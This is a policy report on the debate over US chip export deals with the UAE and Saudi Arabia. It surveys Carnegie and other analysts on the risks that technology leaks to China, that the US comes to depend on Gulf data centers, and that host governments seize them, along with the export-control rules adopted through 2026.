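# What Carnegie and other foreign-policy analysts say about the risks of building AI data centers in the Gulf

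## The Gulf data center deals and the debate about them

Under the Gulf data center deals, announced in May 2025, the United States would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy advanced American chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and host some of the world's largest data centers. Foreign-policy analysts have argued about such deals since at least 2024, through a change of American president and a war in the Gulf. Critics worry that China might get American technology through the Gulf, that the United States might come to depend on data centers it does not control, and that Gulf rulers might use those data centers to win concessions. Supporters reply that the deals bring Gulf money and energy to American companies and push Chinese suppliers out of the region. Several of the most detailed critiques come from researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace,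 a think tank in Washington. Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy, so their views are their own.

### Chips, licenses and what the Gulf offers

Developers train an AI model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it. Training one of the most capable models, known as frontier AI, would take a single chip centuries, so developers link tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips in one data center. They need additional chips to answer users once the model is ready. The computing power for both tasks is called compute. Companies buy more chips when chips give better value. Training has therefore kept using more compute over the past decade, as IAPS's think-tank essay *Compute is a Strategic Resource* points out, even though chips and algorithms have both become more efficient.

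In May 2025 the largest AI data center in the world, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly held around 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI planned to install up to a million of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, according to Carnegie fellows Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy (2025) in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. Each GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so analysts compare stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents."

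The United States can decide who gets these chips because so few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, relying on machines from the Dutch company ASML. For many destinations, an exporter needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, which can refuse or attach conditions. AI chips last only three to five years, so buyers in those places need new approvals each time they replace them. They also cannot easily turn to China, since Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put its output of AI chips in 2025 at 1 to 4 percent of the American figure.

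The Gulf states have money, energy and speed to trade. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, oversees a reported $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth and chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. In their financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. Getting power early therefore matters more to a developer than getting it cheaply in the Gulf. The UAE's overall advantage over the United States in the model is modest, at about 3.5 percent of a data center's lifetime value, which excludes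 the effects of the 2026 war with Iran.

### From the license requirement to the agreements

In late 2023, the Biden administration cut off shipments of advanced chips to the Gulf by requiring licenses for them. Members of both parties were worried about Saudi and Emirati links to China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) recount in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that Gulf leaders then pleaded with American officials to resume the shipments. A few still went ahead. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after G42 had promised to break with its Chinese suppliers, and late that year the administration reportedly licensed H100 chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE.

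In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, a set of worldwide limits on chip exports. A foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. Trusted American companies could each have placed up to 7 percent of their compute in any one country from a broad group that included the Gulf states. Many hundreds of thousands of chips could have reached the Gulf this way, though they would have belonged to several owners. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, noted that the rule also limited sales to democratic allies such as Estonia and Poland.

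The Trump administration announced on May 12, 2025, that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. The older license requirement for the Gulf stayed in place, which gave Washington something to bargain with when President Trump toured the region that week.

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* gives the reported terms of the deals. G42 and American partners would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with room for up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's best chips. Five gigawatts is more than London uses on average. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a partnership between G42, OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank. The UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Saudi Arabia would get about 1 gigawatt of computing power, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips for Humain,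 a state-backed AI company launched the same month as the deals.

Many details of the deals were still unsettled when the leaders announced them. Nobody had said publicly what security conditions would come with the chips, who could use the data centers remotely, or what would happen if one side broke the terms. But the quantities went far beyond Biden's limits. If G42's 100,000 chips a year each match a GB200, two years of deliveries come to 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 320,000 that the diffusion rule would have let a single foreign company accumulate by 2027.

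Deliveries have been much slower than the announcements. In November 2025, around the time of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department approved about 70,000 chips for G42 and Humain together, fewer than the deal was supposed to give G42 alone each year. Stargate UAE was already under construction by then. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast later reported analyst Georgia Adamson's view that the G42 deal had moved slowly and that the government had approved only a fraction of the promised chips. Washington eased its export controls on the UAE in July 2026, but licensing is only one cause of delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project typically takes 22 months from approval to switching on its first chips, so one approved in May 2025 would reach that point around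 March 2027. Most of the 5-gigawatt campus was still only planned in late 2026.

### Three strategies

Winter-Levy wrote about the subject before any of these agreements existed. His autumn 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy*, starts with an AI summit in Riyadh where American and Chinese companies pitched their products side by side. He wrote that American AI companies wanted Gulf capital and energy, and that some policymakers in Washington saw a chance to use American compute to draw the two states away from China and strengthen a coalition against Iran.

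That December he published a longer study with the Carnegie Endowment, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024). It is based on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials, some of them in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. He sorts American opinion into three strategies, which he calls control, diffusion and leverage.

People who favor control would keep the most advanced chips, data centers and model weights within a small group of close allies that includes Britain, Japan and the Netherlands but not Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Winter-Levy finds the clearest statement of the reasoning in a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects AI to transform science and weaponry within a few years. If he is right, a large data center is a strategic asset on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and it would be reckless to put it in a country whose government could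 copy the model weights or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. The other argument is safety. The race between the United States and China already gives both a reason to cut corners on testing, and each new competitor would make restraint harder. Control appeals most to national security officials and to analysts who think that powerful AI will arrive soon and suddenly. The case for control depends heavily on that forecast, because a short lead matters a great deal only if something decisive happens while it lasts.

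Diffusion, the opposite policy, means getting American chips, models and cloud services into foreign markets as fast as possible. The best argument for it is that a government or company that has built its systems on one supplier's cloud finds it expensive to switch, so a customer who signs with Microsoft this year may not move to Huawei for a long time. On this view, refusing to sell gives the customer to a rival and helps the rival's industry grow, as American controls on commercial satellites may have done. Chipmakers, Meta and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen support versions of this strategy. They have an obvious commercial interest, as Winter-Levy notes, but some independent scholars reach a similar view for a different reason. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity have changed the balance of power slowly, as they spread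 across whole economies. Many advocates of diffusion accordingly expect AI to take decades to have its full effect, in which case a lead of a year or two in the laboratory would matter little.

The third group would sell the chips, but only on certain conditions. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI want security and safety rules that require buyers to protect model weights from theft, report AI incidents, and check who is renting the chips. Others would ask for much more, such as an end to military exercises with China or support for an American diplomatic initiative. Leverage depends less than the other two strategies on how fast AI advances and more on how fast Chinese chip production grows, since the bargaining power lasts only as long as buyers have no other supplier. Winter-Levy also warns that American officials may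 misjudge how badly a country wants the chips, and that companies racing for customers do not want to lose time to negotiations.

He does not side with any of the three groups. He calls the grouping crude and points out that someone can favor controls on chips but oppose them on software. He thought the Biden administration was drifting toward leverage.

### The case for limits and the case for building

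*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (Allen, Adamson and colleagues, 2025) came out of a visit to the UAE in late 2024. It combines the views of Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, with those of Heim and Winter-Levy. The UAE embassy suggested and arranged some of the group's meetings, though the group was free to decline its suggestions. They came back convinced that the UAE was serious about AI. They also learned that G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times more data center capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided for. The report recommends supporting projects that Microsoft leads while staying wary of the UAE's wider plans. Much of its evidence comes from private conversations with Emirati officials and company executives, who wanted the visitors' good opinion. Those conversations are good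 evidence of the UAE's ambition but much weaker evidence of how it would behave once it had the chips. The group itself treats official assurances about China with some suspicion.

After mapping the debate in the earlier paper, Winter-Levy took a side in the *Foreign Policy* article about offshoring, published on May 8, 2025. In it, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue for a deal with strict terms. American companies could build some data centers in the Gulf with local partners, but would have to keep their largest and most advanced ones elsewhere. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors, pass their own export control laws and let Americans verify how the chips are used. The proposal follows the leverage position described in the earlier paper, but borrows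 limits on chips and data centers from the control position.

In their second article, published eight days later while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested judging the deals, as details emerged, by how many chips they allow, whether the chips go to one state-backed company or several competitors, what security rules apply and what Washington gets in exchange. Humain's first 18,000 chips did not trouble them, but they worried that the quantities under discussion for G42 meant one company might be able to assemble a cluster at the frontier. They also doubted the value of the investment pledges the administration was celebrating, since such totals often include projects already under way. Their position had changed little by June 2026, when they and Teddy Tawil advised the United States to work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily.

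Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, is among the most persistent advocates of building. In a July 2 *Foreign Policy* article, Soliman (2025) argues that Saudi Arabia and the UAE have shown they prefer the United States to China by working with American companies and investing in American infrastructure, and that China will fill the gap if Washington turns them away because they are autocracies. He also thinks the United States is short of power and cannot fix that quickly. He told a reporter, in a story KVIA carried, that new energy infrastructure takes capital, land and time. His December report, *From Crude to Compute* (2025), proposes a shared Gulf system of energy, data centers and AI services, tied to American companies, that would become the world's third great center of compute.

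General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, supported that report. The Middle East Institute also organized a think-tank trip to the UAE in December 2025 that the country's embassy paid for, according to a participant's account in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). Soliman's report states that its opinions are his alone, and these ties don't refute it. They are a reason to look for other evidence where he relies on Gulf governments' stated intentions, as with the embassy's help to Allen and his co-authors.

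Daniel Benaim makes a more guarded case for building. He was the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for the Arabian Peninsula and is now also at the Middle East Institute. In *Compute Is the New Oil*, a December 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he expects the deals to carry American AI to billions of users in Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East, often through Gulf networks in places where American companies rarely go alone. He judges the risks mostly manageable, but he also calls for many of the same safeguards as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, including rules to keep Huawei away from the hardware, monitoring of customers who rent chips remotely, and a readiness to stop shipments if a partner breaks the terms.

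Benaim disagrees with Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy mainly about how much computing power the Gulf should have. Benaim welcomes the prospect that the region could overtake Europe and India, provided the safeguards are good. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think safeguards cannot make up for the large number of chips, because a government's interests may change after the chips arrive. Neither side claims that the safeguards existed when Trump announced the deals. Benaim, who supports the deals, wrote seven months later that leakage was a real danger and that Washington still needed to get the details right.

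## How American technology could reach China through the Gulf

Leakage means any route by which China obtains American chips, computing power, models or know-how through the Gulf. Someone could ship the chips on to China, or Chinese customers could rent them over the internet. Hackers or employees could steal the weights of an American model that runs in a Gulf data center. Gulf investors and engineers could also help Chinese AI companies directly. A safeguard against one of these routes often does nothing about the others, so guards who keep every chip in Abu Dhabi would not prevent a company in Shanghai from training a model on those chips remotely.

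### What each route would take

A smuggler would need a licensed buyer willing to resell its chips, or a trader willing to lie about the final customer. The UAE is a large trading hub, so a smuggler would have plenty of cargo to hide chips among. American officials can catch smuggling by visiting data centers and checking the chips against export records. They would have more trouble tracking a few hundred chips spread over many small buyers than chips on a large campus where American companies also work.

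The best-known suspicions about smuggling concern Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in November 2026 over fears that it had diverted chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. If the reports are right, a suspect buyer can get a very large number of chips before the government acts.

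Renting chips is much easier than getting them across a border. A Chinese company opens an account with a data center operator, uploads its data, trains a model and downloads the weights. If the customer is a subsidiary registered in a third country, the operator may not realize that the parent company is Chinese. Operators can check who owns their customers and watch for anyone using thousands of chips for weeks at a time, as a large training run would. CSIS doubted in January 2025 that existing security frameworks covered this kind of monitoring well.

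An American developer that serves Gulf users from Abu Dhabi stores a copy of its model weights there, creating another place where an employee or a hacker might steal them. Copying the files would leave the originals in place, so the developer might never notice. Its best chance of detecting the theft would be to log who opens the files and set alarms for unusually large transfers out of the building. After one theft, the thief could run the model on other chips for years.

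Gulf investors can finance Chinese AI without breaking any American export rule. A sovereign wealth fund can buy a stake in a Chinese developer or chipmaker, which then spends the money on engineers and equipment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that American investors face legal limits on financing these industries in China, so state-backed Gulf funds would have an advantage over them. Company filings and the press usually reveal large stakes, but funds can hold smaller ones through intermediaries. Know-how is even harder to trace, because an engineer who has learned to run a large American cluster can advise a Chinese partner in conversation.

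### G42's break with China

Most of the public evidence about the UAE concerns G42. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had business links to China before G42 became an American partner. The Wire China found that he was executive director of the Beijing subsidiary of Pegasus, which signed a 2017 agreement with Huawei, the Chinese telecom and chip company. G42's own data centers contained Huawei equipment. In December 2023, under American pressure, Xiao told the *Financial Times* that G42 could not work with both the United States and China.

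When the CSIS group visited G42 in late 2024, a senior representative said the company had sold its passive investments in three Chinese technology companies, ByteDance, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. G42's $10 billion investment arm had already told the *Financial Times* that it had sold everything it held in China. G42 also said it had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, although one representative admitted that a sizable part had already lost much of its value.

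Microsoft officials supported this account, telling the group that Microsoft staff had visited G42's facilities and seen workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. Microsoft was not a neutral source, because it was seeking chip licenses for its UAE projects. But American inspectors could check its claim, which concerned particular equipment in particular buildings, and the CSIS paper accepts that G42 had separated itself from Chinese AI technology at the company level.

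The break prepared the way for Microsoft's investment in G42. The Jerusalem Post reports that the deal came with a binding security framework, drawn up in consultation with both governments, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The terms reportedly bar G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and require it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, then a White House technology adviser, called the deal a positive development because it had pushed out Huawei.

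At the time of the visit, G42 and its data center company, Khazna, were building three sites for Microsoft with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts. That is about 3 percent of the capacity of the campus announced in May 2025, so good conduct at the Microsoft sites would be limited evidence of how the rest would be run.

CSIS analysts toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 said it had adopted more than 100 security controls from a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency. The analysts could not fully verify this, but what they saw was consistent with normal commercial practice. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* adds that G42 used only Western hardware in its UAE data centers, to avoid Chinese backdoors, and encrypted the computing systems.

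The authors were less sure that commercial security is good enough. Companies design it mainly to protect privacy and stop criminals, while China could use its intelligence services to steal models. The authors cited a RAND analysis finding that protecting model weights would take much better security than AI companies or cloud providers had achieved anywhere. A Chinese hacker might therefore steal the same model from a data center in Virginia, but putting a copy in the Gulf gives the hacker another place to try, with staff who may answer to another government.

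### Reasons to doubt the break

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate. CSIS analysts conclude that this looks more like a reorganization than a real divestment. They also note that Lunate advertises a fund whose largest holding is the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The fund matters less than the transferred holdings, because buying Alibaba's listed shares from other investors gives the company no new money.

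Other Emirati companies have not made a comparable break. The state-owned telecom company e& launched a computing platform for 5G networks with Huawei in March 2022, months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, e& signed another agreement with Huawei to make its networks more energy-efficient, and the agreement mentions data centers. As of 2021, e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company that builds Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. Analysts at CSIS could not tell whether Huawei's work would affect any site that an American company operates.

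Beijing's silence also made them wonder whether China and the UAE had a quiet understanding. China has retaliated when other countries removed its equipment, but it did not publicly complain about G42. This is weak evidence, because China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 by Emirati estimates, and it may have decided that one company was not worth a quarrel.

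In July 2024 the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, in western China, which may have let Chinese officers learn about the Western aircraft that the UAE flies. Since July 2026, the United States has let the UAE's armed forces buy advanced chips without a license. The exercise is relevant to that decision, though it is not evidence that anyone would share AI chips.

Emirati officials did not promise the CSIS group a complete break with China. One government strategist called the idea "anathema." Others repeatedly said they were willing to give up Chinese AI because they thought American technology was better, which suggests their commitment might weaken if China caught up. The UAE government paid some delegation members' travel costs but had no say in the report, which is skeptical enough to make the payment a minor concern.

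### Saudi Arabia

There is less evidence about Saudi Arabia, and more of it concerns money and partnerships. CSIS reported in January 2025 that Saudi Arabia was expanding joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, and had recently invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models. That figure may be the total for the funding round, which would make the Saudi share smaller. Either way, Saudi money was helping a Chinese company build models that compete with American ones, and inspecting Saudi data centers would not have detected or prevented that.

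Saudi Arabia has also held joint military exercises with China, but Washington has kept more control over chip exports there. The 2026 rule that eased exports to the UAE did not cover Saudi Arabia, so companies there still need licenses for advanced chips, and American officials can attach conditions to each license.

### Safeguards proposed and safeguards in force

In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed the protections they thought a good agreement should include. The table matches these protections to the four routes and compares them with what was publicly in place at the UAE's companies and under American rules by late 2026.

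| Route | What Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy asked for | What was publicly in place by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping chips onward | American approval before any re-export or transfer, and regular reports on where the chips are | Re-export to China needs a license, as do deliveries to unapproved companies in the UAE |
| Renting chips remotely | No Chinese use for training advanced models or for military or intelligence work | A license requirement when a data center gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute |
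| Stealing model weights | National Security Agency guidance, security equal to that of federal contractors handling unclassified data, and no Huawei or ZTE networking equipment | G42's own controls and the Microsoft agreement |
| Investment and know-how | No Chinese ownership of companies receiving many chips, and limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors | G42's announced divestment |

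They also wanted Gulf governments to guarantee the terms in law and cooperate with American investigators. If a partner broke the terms, Washington could refuse to supply replacement chips.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would let Chinese customers use Gulf data centers for all but the purposes they find most worrying. They think the United States gains when Chinese companies depend on foreign cloud services, and that a complete ban would divide the digital world further and undercut America's long defense of an open internet. Blocking only certain uses is difficult, as they acknowledge, because cloud companies have limited knowledge of what customers do with rented chips. A customer training a military model has a strong incentive to describe it as something else.

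For years it was unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could regulate rentals, because export law mostly covers goods and technology that move. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS that power, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. In November BIS issued its own rule, which applies to the chips instead of the rental. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipments.

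According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to ship chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million on a measure called total processing performance, which is based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than half a percent of what xAI's largest data center held in 2025.

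Like the Carnegie proposal, the rule restricts Chinese access without banning it, but it limits how much compute Chinese customers can use, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would limit what they can use it for. Amounts are easier to check, since operators have to know how many chips customers rent to bill them. Small military projects could still fit under the limit. A Chinese company might also rent from several unconnected data centers, though training one large model that way would be hard. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer with a well-hidden Chinese owner could still avoid the limit.

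G42 documents that the CSIS group saw in 2024 suggest what conditions actual licenses contain. G42 had to avoid blacklisted companies, accept inspections, keep records, monitor computer security and tell BIS about any breach. G42 said it also looked closely at customers who train frontier models. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called for many similar terms a few months later. The CSIS group needed more technical detail to judge how well the controls worked.

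The United States stopped requiring many of these licenses in July 2026. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the UAE's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and they must apply again if they have not become American companies by then. The rule sets no security standard for their data centers and no limit on Emirati investment in China, so any such terms would have to come from separate agreements.

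The July rule kept the controls in part 744 of the export regulations, which cover dangerous uses and users. BIS put its November restriction on remote access in the same part, so G42 should need a license to get new chips for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Model weights have less protection, because the November rule formally removed the export classification that the diffusion rule had created for them.

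### Can monitoring manage the risk?

Benaim and other supporters of the deals think that monitoring and enforcement can keep leakage manageable. They have some good evidence that this is true of smuggling and rentals. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. Most of the chips were to go to American companies, which face American penalties if they break the rules. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agree that an American operator is safer than a Gulf company with sole control.

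Microsoft executives defended the UAE contract by telling the CSIS group that Chinese companies would have taken it if Microsoft had not, leaving Washington with no inspectors or contract terms to rely on. This argument was stronger for G42's existing systems, which contained Huawei equipment, than it is for the giant campus, because China makes too few AI chips to fill a campus that size.

G42's complaints suggest the controls have had some effect. One of its executives told the CSIS group that compliance costs were too high and that G42 was losing customers to companies with looser rules. He wanted Washington to apply the same requirements worldwide. His complaint also shows why an operator would be tempted to relax its checks once it no longer has to apply for each license.

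Monitoring is a much less convincing safeguard against the theft of model weights and know-how, because officials who can count chips and operators who can measure the compute they rent out still can't track every copied file or conversation between engineers. The safest way to protect a model is to keep its weights out of any data center that couldn't stop a hostile state from stealing them. Based on the RAND analysis, that would rule out most American data centers too.

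Enforcement also depends on how willing Washington is to punish a friendly government. A former Commerce official said in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) that the July rule would end the debates inside the administration over licenses for companies like G42. Those debates were partly about whether G42 might serve Chinese customers. The UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the multilateral groups that coordinate export controls.

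Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee suspect a conflict of interest. Their report, *American National Security For Sale*, describes how a firm associated with Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the 2025 inauguration. The report is partisan and does not prove that the purchase changed any decision about chips. But the purchase gives President Trump a personal reason to go easy on G42, and monitoring would be of little use if his administration did not act on the findings.

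### Direct sales to China

The case against Gulf data centers became harder to make in December 2025, when the Trump administration decided to allow sales of some advanced chips to China itself. BIS set out the terms the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule limits China and Macau together to half as many of a given chip as American customers receive. It also requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips.

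A Chinese company that can buy a chip legally has less reason to smuggle it through Dubai or rent it in Abu Dhabi. The policy also puts American negotiators in an awkward position, because they are asking Gulf companies to turn away large Chinese customers that Nvidia may be able to supply directly.

The January policy was aimed at chips such as Nvidia's H200, though, which is a generation older than the Blackwell chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025. China would still gain from access to the newer chips. Sales to China could also fall below the limit of half of American sales, depending on how many licenses BIS grants and whether Beijing lets its companies buy. The fewer chips China gets directly, the more the Gulf routes matter. Legal chip sales also don't reduce the danger that someone steals an American model from a Gulf data center. They could increase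 it, because a thief with more good chips could make more use of the model.

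## Whether the United States would come to depend on Gulf data centers

Even if inspectors stopped every leak to China, the United States might still regret building in the Gulf if American companies came to depend on data centers there. Strategic dependence means relying on foreign facilities that nobody could replace quickly, where losing them or being denied access would do serious harm. A data center in Abu Dhabi that serves banks in Dubai does not make the United States dependent in this sense, nor does one whose work an American company could move to spare machines in Ohio within a week.

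In a May 2025 *Foreign Policy* article, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that the United States could come to depend on Gulf data centers. They suggested that Washington might be about to give up something as valuable as Alaska, which Russia sold to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million. Alaskan oil has since brought the state more than $180 billion. They also recalled that the United States spent half a century struggling to free itself from Middle Eastern oil, while successive presidents courted the region's dictators.

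The Alaska comparison is weaker than the oil one, because Russia gave up the land for good, whereas AI chips wear out in a few years and Washington can refuse to replace them. But CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out that compute, unlike oil, has no single place where a country can capture it. It depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, and the Gulf offers only the last two. Relying on other countries for compute is worse than relying on them for oil in one way, because governments can store oil for an emergency but can't stockpile computing power.

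The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. The computing power behind frontier AI is a strategic asset.
2. Enough of it would move to the Gulf for its loss to matter.
3. The host government might withhold it, seize it or fail to protect it.
4. The United States could build elsewhere, so it has no need to take the risk.

Supporters of the deals mostly accept that frontier compute is strategic. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, writes that a 5-gigawatt cluster begins to resemble strategic infrastructure. Supporters disagree with the critics about the other three claims.

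### How much computing power would move

In their second article that May, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called a deal for tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. Buyers could still use that many chips to model nuclear weapons, but customers around the world can already rent that much computing power remotely, so a limit that low would achieve little. A Saudi or Emirati company that acquired more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would be on its way to building frontier-scale data centers. With more than a million by 2027, it might be able to build the largest training cluster in the world.

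By their estimate, the diffusion rule's cap of 320,000 H100 equivalents would have left a foreign company about a year behind the frontier in 2027. The table converts the reported UAE quantities into H100 equivalents, assuming every chip is a GB200 worth 2.5 H100s.

| Quantity | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All UAE imports, per year | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| American companies' share, per year | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
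| G42's share, per year | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| G42's share over two years | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| G42's approval of November 2025 | 35,000 | 87,500 |

G42 would pass 400,000 during its second year of full deliveries and would need four years to reach a million from its own share. Its first big approval was much smaller. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that G42 and Humain could each buy up to 35,000 chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* counts them in GB300s, a newer chip than the GB200, so the 87,500 estimate is probably a little low. The limit on G42's purchases ended in July 2026, when it became able to import chips without a license.

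These benchmarks measure whether a Gulf company could compete with American developers. American dependence on the Gulf would come mostly from the chips that American companies install there for themselves. Giving those companies four fifths of the imports makes misuse less likely, but it also places up to a million H100-equivalents of their capacity in one small country each year. The diffusion rule limited the share of a company's capacity in any one such country to 7 percent, so an American company that lost all its chips in the UAE would still have had at least 93 percent of its capacity. The US government has not announced a similar limit since.

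The 2025 benchmarks are also becoming outdated. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 GB200s, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, by December 2025. That same month, Benaim wrote in Foreign Affairs that the Abu Dhabi campus could become the world's largest concentration of AI computing power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that less than a year later, SpaceX was proposing a 6-gigawatt campus in Arizona. With as many chips per megawatt as Abilene, that campus would hold about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, and 400,000 would be roughly 5 percent of that. SpaceX may never build it at that size, but a company with 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 will probably be further from the frontier than Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected when they chose the number.

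The Gulf's share of the world's AI computing capacity will stay a useful measure for longer than a count of its chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Soliman puts the combined plans of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 gigawatts, so the three countries might host somewhat less than a tenth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit share would be enough to do real damage if someone could credibly take it offline, much as oil exporters can by cutting production, but they don't estimate how much. The damage would depend heavily on which developers lost capacity, since one that trained its best models in Abu Dhabi could lose far more than a tenth of its own compute.

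As of late 2026, the United States does not depend on Gulf data centers. About three quarters of the world's advanced AI compute was in the United States in 2025, and most of the Abu Dhabi campus has not been built. The danger is that companies will come to depend on the Gulf as they build more data centers there.

### Whether the host would seize it

The advocates of control in Winter-Levy's 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment fear that officials in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh might take over the data centers on their soil if they thought a major breakthrough was close. Besides Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal, the study cites the nationalization of Western oil interests by Iran and Saudi Arabia, which it dates to the 1950s. But Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of its oil company, Aramco, in stages between 1973 and 1980. It paid compensation, and the American companies kept buying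 Saudi oil. That precedent suggests that a host is more likely to demand better terms over several years than to seize the data centers by force.

A data center would also be less worth seizing than a canal. Egypt has collected tolls at Suez for decades, but a government that seized a data center would get chips with only a few years of life left and could not expect Nvidia to replace them. It might struggle to combine several companies' data centers into one large cluster, which is one reason Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to divide the chips among several owners. Seizure would mainly tempt a ruler who believed that two or three years of extra compute could be decisive, so people who expect AI to change the balance of power slowly have much less reason to worry about seizure.

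Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's preference for American operators has some support in law, because governments can claim authority over their own companies abroad as well as over everything on their own territory. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States. They found that, by investment value, American companies operated 48 percent of all the projects and 56 percent of those described as AI projects. Including data centers on American soil, they estimate that Washington could claim some authority over about 76 percent of the world's compute.

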